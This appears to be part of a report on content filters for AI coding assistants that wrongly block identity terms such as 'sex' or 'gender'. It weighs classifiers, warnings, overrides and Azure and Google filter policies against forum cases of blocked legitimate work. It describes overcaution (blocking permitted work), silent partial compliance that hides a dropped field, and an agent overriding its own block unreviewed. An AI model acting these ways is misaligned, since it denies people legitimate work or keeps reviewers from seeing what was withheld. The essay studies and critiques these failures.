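A filter that checked only the assistant's output would not be triggered by words already in a developer's files. The assistant could complete the `creatinine_mg_dl` line in a schema full of sex and gender fields, though the filter might still remove a new "gender" column. This design would also miss some harmful requests. If someone asks for a function that rejects applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods, the request names the group, but the finished code may contain only postcodes.

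### Filters that read the surrounding code

A classifier that reads the surrounding code could in principle allow "sex" in a pay-gap report and flag it in a credit rule. The best recent figures come from conversations with AI assistants. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested their own classifier and seven other models, allowing each to flag at most 5 percent of harmless items. Their classifier caught 78.6 percent of harmful requests and 93.2 percent of harmful responses. The next best models caught about 66 percent of each.

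If the figures for responses applied to the 100,000 invented suggestions, the classifier would stop about 93 harmful suggestions and block 4,995 legitimate ones, or about 54 for each harmful one stopped. That is far fewer than the blanket filter's 999, but more than four times the invented narrower filter's 12. The narrower filter's assumed 1 percent wrongful-block rate with 80 percent detection may therefore be optimistic.

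The comparison also shows why a classifier needs scores that work at different thresholds. F1, a common accuracy measure, combines the share of harmful items a system catches with the share of its flags that are correct. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost matched the new classifier's F1 on requests, at 88.5 percent against 88.8. But under the 5 percent limit it caught only 46.6 percent of harmful requests. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold enough to spare harmless requests also lets many harmful ones through.

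Ovalle and colleagues designed their classifier for English conversation, and recommend that users choose a threshold by testing it on a labelled sample of their own data. For a coding assistant, that sample should include hospital schemas, hiring audits and moderation tests, because a threshold that looks fine on ordinary code could be far too strict for these cases.

Evidence on harmless code is encouraging but limited. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes HERALD, a classifier that follows a language model's internal activity from layer to layer. HERALD flagged no harmless code prompts with any of the four models tested, and fewer than 1.5 percent of harmless prompts on average. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gave a guardrail called Arbiter a harder test, using harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "kill" for ending a computer process.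 Arbiter wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of them. Neither result covers code chosen for its identity terms.

A company can also give a model a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that read a policy written by the customer, judge text against it and show their reasoning. A coding company's policy could allow sex and gender in schemas, statistics and medical formulas, but flag code that gives people different credit limits because of their sex or gender. If the model made a mistake, the company could read its reasoning and change the policy without training a new classifier.

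The drawback is that safety reasoning takes a lot of computing power, up to 16 percent of OpenAI's total in some launches. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In some areas it runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the slower model only on the content they select.

A word list could do this first step for a coding assistant. A match on "sex" would send the suggestion to a slower model that checks the surrounding code, instead of blocking it. If 2 percent of suggestions contained an identity term, the slower model would check only that 2 percent. Developers of patient-record software would still wait longer for suggestions than developers of warehouse software, but they would usually get them.

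### Warnings and explanations

The assistant could also show a suggestion with a warning, such as "This rule changes the credit limit based on sex." A developer who hadn't meant to do that could delete the line, and one writing a kidney formula could ignore a similar warning.

Warnings work only if developers read them, and developers would soon learn to dismiss a warning that appeared on every identity term. In the invented example, it would be right once in 1,000 times. The narrower filter would produce 1,079 warnings, of which 80 would be right, or about one in 13. That rate may be tolerable if the warning is short, though a developer who works only on patient records would see far more false alarms than average.

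GitHub already lets customers either block Copilot suggestions that match public code or see them with a link to the source and its licence. It describes no such option for Copilot's filters on harmful content, although a warning that a credit rule refers to an applicant's sex would be no harder to display than a warning about a licence.

If the assistant blocks something, it can at least explain why. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 599 people, who each rated 18 interactions with an AI system. People saw no refusals, a few or many, with or without a reason. Explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when these were rare, but not when they were frequent.

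The refusals in that experiment were due to missing or conflicting information, not safety, and the participants weren't writing code. Still, a filter that stops at every "gender" field would probably annoy people even if it explained its refusals perfectly. The participants also preferred false answers to refusals, although they could tell those answers were less accurate, so user satisfaction alone is a poor guide to how much an assistant should refuse.

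Some responses fall between refusing and helping. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) distinguishes a plain refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a change of subject, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information that the person can't act on, without openly refusing. This might be a gentle way to handle a dangerous question in conversation, but a coding assistant that did the same would write a program that runs without the "gender" field and not tell the developer. A visible refusal is safer because the developer knows that something is missing.

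GitHub's push protection addresses a different problem, but it explains each block and lets developers override it. It stops them from accidentally uploading passwords and access keys, which GitHub calls secrets. GitHub's *Working with push protection from the command line* shows an error message that names the type of secret, the file and the line. The developer can remove the secret, or open a link and choose a reason for keeping it, such as "It's a false positive". After choosing a reason, they have three hours to upload the code again.

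A similar message for Copilot could be as short as "Suggestion hidden because of 'sex' in line 12. Show it?" The developer would know which word caused the block and could override it immediately. If GitHub counted how often people chose "false positive" for each word, it would have a rough measure of wrongful blocks, which its published safety tests don't provide. Some people would choose that reason dishonestly, so GitHub would need to check the count against a sample of the code.

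### Azure's adjustable filters

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Azure OpenAI customers can choose a separate filter setting for each category of harm, and for prompts and answers.

| What the filter blocks | Who can choose this |
|---|---|
| Low, medium and high severity | Everyone |
| Medium and high severity (the default) | Everyone |
| High severity only | Everyone |
| Nothing, but it labels harmful content | Approved customers |
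| Nothing | Approved customers |

A developer can also choose different settings for individual requests. A hospital could use the "high only" setting for psychiatrists' notes and the default for its public chatbot. Microsoft also lets customers add their own word lists, so an online forum could block slurs that its members use against each other without blocking identity terms.

With these settings, Azure can label medium-severity content without blocking it, and an application could turn the label into a warning. Replacing the block on high-severity content with a warning requires Microsoft's approval. Microsoft doesn't offer labels without blocks for agents. This makes some sense because an agent may be working with nobody there to read a warning, but the agent could put the warning in its pull request for a reviewer.

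Adjustable settings don't help when the classifier makes a serious mistake. On April 30, Bell (2026) reported in *Azure OpenAI API* that Azure had blocked a prompt even though his startup had set the filters to stop only high-severity content. His team found nothing in the prompt that seemed high-risk. They removed everything that anyone might misunderstand, but Azure blocked it again. The startup's product has to process sensitive material, so Bell asked how to have the filtering removed.

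Three days later Bell wrote that Microsoft had turned down his request for modified guardrails. Microsoft gave the reason as "Unmanaged" and said it was not accepting applications to become a managed customer. Bell's team had been building the product for a year, and he called the decision "a serious blocker". He didn't publish the prompt, so others can't judge whether the block was wrongful. But the reason for the refusal concerned his company's relationship with Microsoft, not the prompt or the product.

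### Who can get an exception

The refusal followed Microsoft's rules. Microsoft accepts requests to turn off filters only from managed customers, who have a Microsoft account team, and from members of an eligible program. According to its older documentation, customers can't currently become managed. A large hospital group may already have an account team, but a new company or a small charity probably doesn't.

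In September 2024, more than a year and a half before Microsoft refused Bell's request, Garcia Munoz was working with a non-profit that wanted to build chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. The filters classified some of the non-profit's material as sensitive, and the same rule was an obstacle to getting an exception (Garcia Munoz, 2024, *Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*).

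A third case shows what customers do without an exception. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes an assistant that answers patients' vaccination questions from public-health sources. Azure let through "Do they contain poisons?" but repeatedly blocked "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" A Microsoft moderator suggested clearer prompts, cleaner data and a check of the filter settings. A volunteer suggested rewriting such questions in neutral clinical language before sending them to the model.

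The filter may have reacted to the identity term "autism" in the blocked question, but the volunteer thought it had reacted to the false claim. Rota could test this by replacing "autism" with "asthma", which would keep the claim false but remove the identity term. Either way, a patient with a common worry received an error instead of a correction.

Three forum posts can't show how Microsoft treats customers in general, but the rule is public. Under it, a hospital with an account team may be able to get an exemption, while a startup with the same software and safeguards can't. If small organizations often serve groups that large companies overlook, the rule could add to the unequal burden on those groups.

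Microsoft has reasons to be careful. Reviewing a customer takes time, and turning off a filter for high-severity content could allow threats or instructions for self-harm. An existing relationship with a customer makes it easier to check who they are, but it is a poor substitute for asking what the software does, who can use it and how the customer would detect abuse.

Google, by contrast, leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, according to its *Safety and content filters*. Customers can't change a few other filters, such as those against child sexual abuse material. A startup like Bell's might therefore need no exception for ordinary sensitive text, although Gemini could still refuse to answer.

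Google does restrict one setting, `BLOCK_NONE`, which returns the filter's scores without blocking anything, so that customers can apply their own rules. According to an error message quoted in *Issue with LLM-specific metrics in Google Cloud Vertex AI Evaluation Framework*, customers can get access by obtaining approval through a Google account team or by switching to monthly invoices. Here too, access depends on the customer's business relationship and not on the software's purpose.

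A developer whose "gender" column has disappeared from Copilot can't use any of these settings, because they belong to services for companies that build their own applications. The developer could switch to an assistant built on a model with looser filters, if their employer allows it, but GitHub describes no setting that would fix the problem in Copilot.

### Overrides and misuse

One objection to an override is that people will use it for code the filter should stop. A developer who wants to lower women's credit limits can click "false positive" as easily as someone writing a patient schema. The filter cannot check the reason, and people who get used to clicking may approve a harmful suggestion without reading it.

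For a column name, though, the override adds almost no risk, because a block barely delays someone who wants to discriminate. The block helps by making careless people look again, and an override with a clear message can do that too. The message may even work better than a missing suggestion, because it tells the developer what to look for.

Slurs need more care, because producing 10,000 different insults aimed at a real person is far easier with a model than by hand. An assistant could therefore show a blocked column name after one click, ask for a reason before it helps with a list of slurs, and refuse to write abuse in bulk. The most dangerous requests might have no override, or one that only a reviewer can approve.

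GitHub's protection against leaked passwords already works similarly. By default, developers can bypass a block, and doing so creates an alert in the project, according to GitHub's *Manage push protection bypass requests for secret scanning with the REST API* (2025). An organization can also limit bypassing to certain people or roles and review everyone else's requests, as GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection* explains. These requests expire after seven days.

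A review that takes days would be impractical for a "gender" column, since the developer would type the column by hand before anyone replied. Such a review could suit a team that needs thousands of realistic threats to test its moderation software, because one approval could cover the whole project. The alerts would also let a manager notice if someone on an unrelated project kept asking for slurs.

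Coding agents need a stricter rule, because if an agent can choose "false positive" for itself, no person has to look at the code before the block is overridden. The agent could instead finish the rest of the task, list the withheld lines in its pull request and leave the decision to the reviewer. The reviewer of a patient schema could then notice the missing "sex" field before the hospital used the software.
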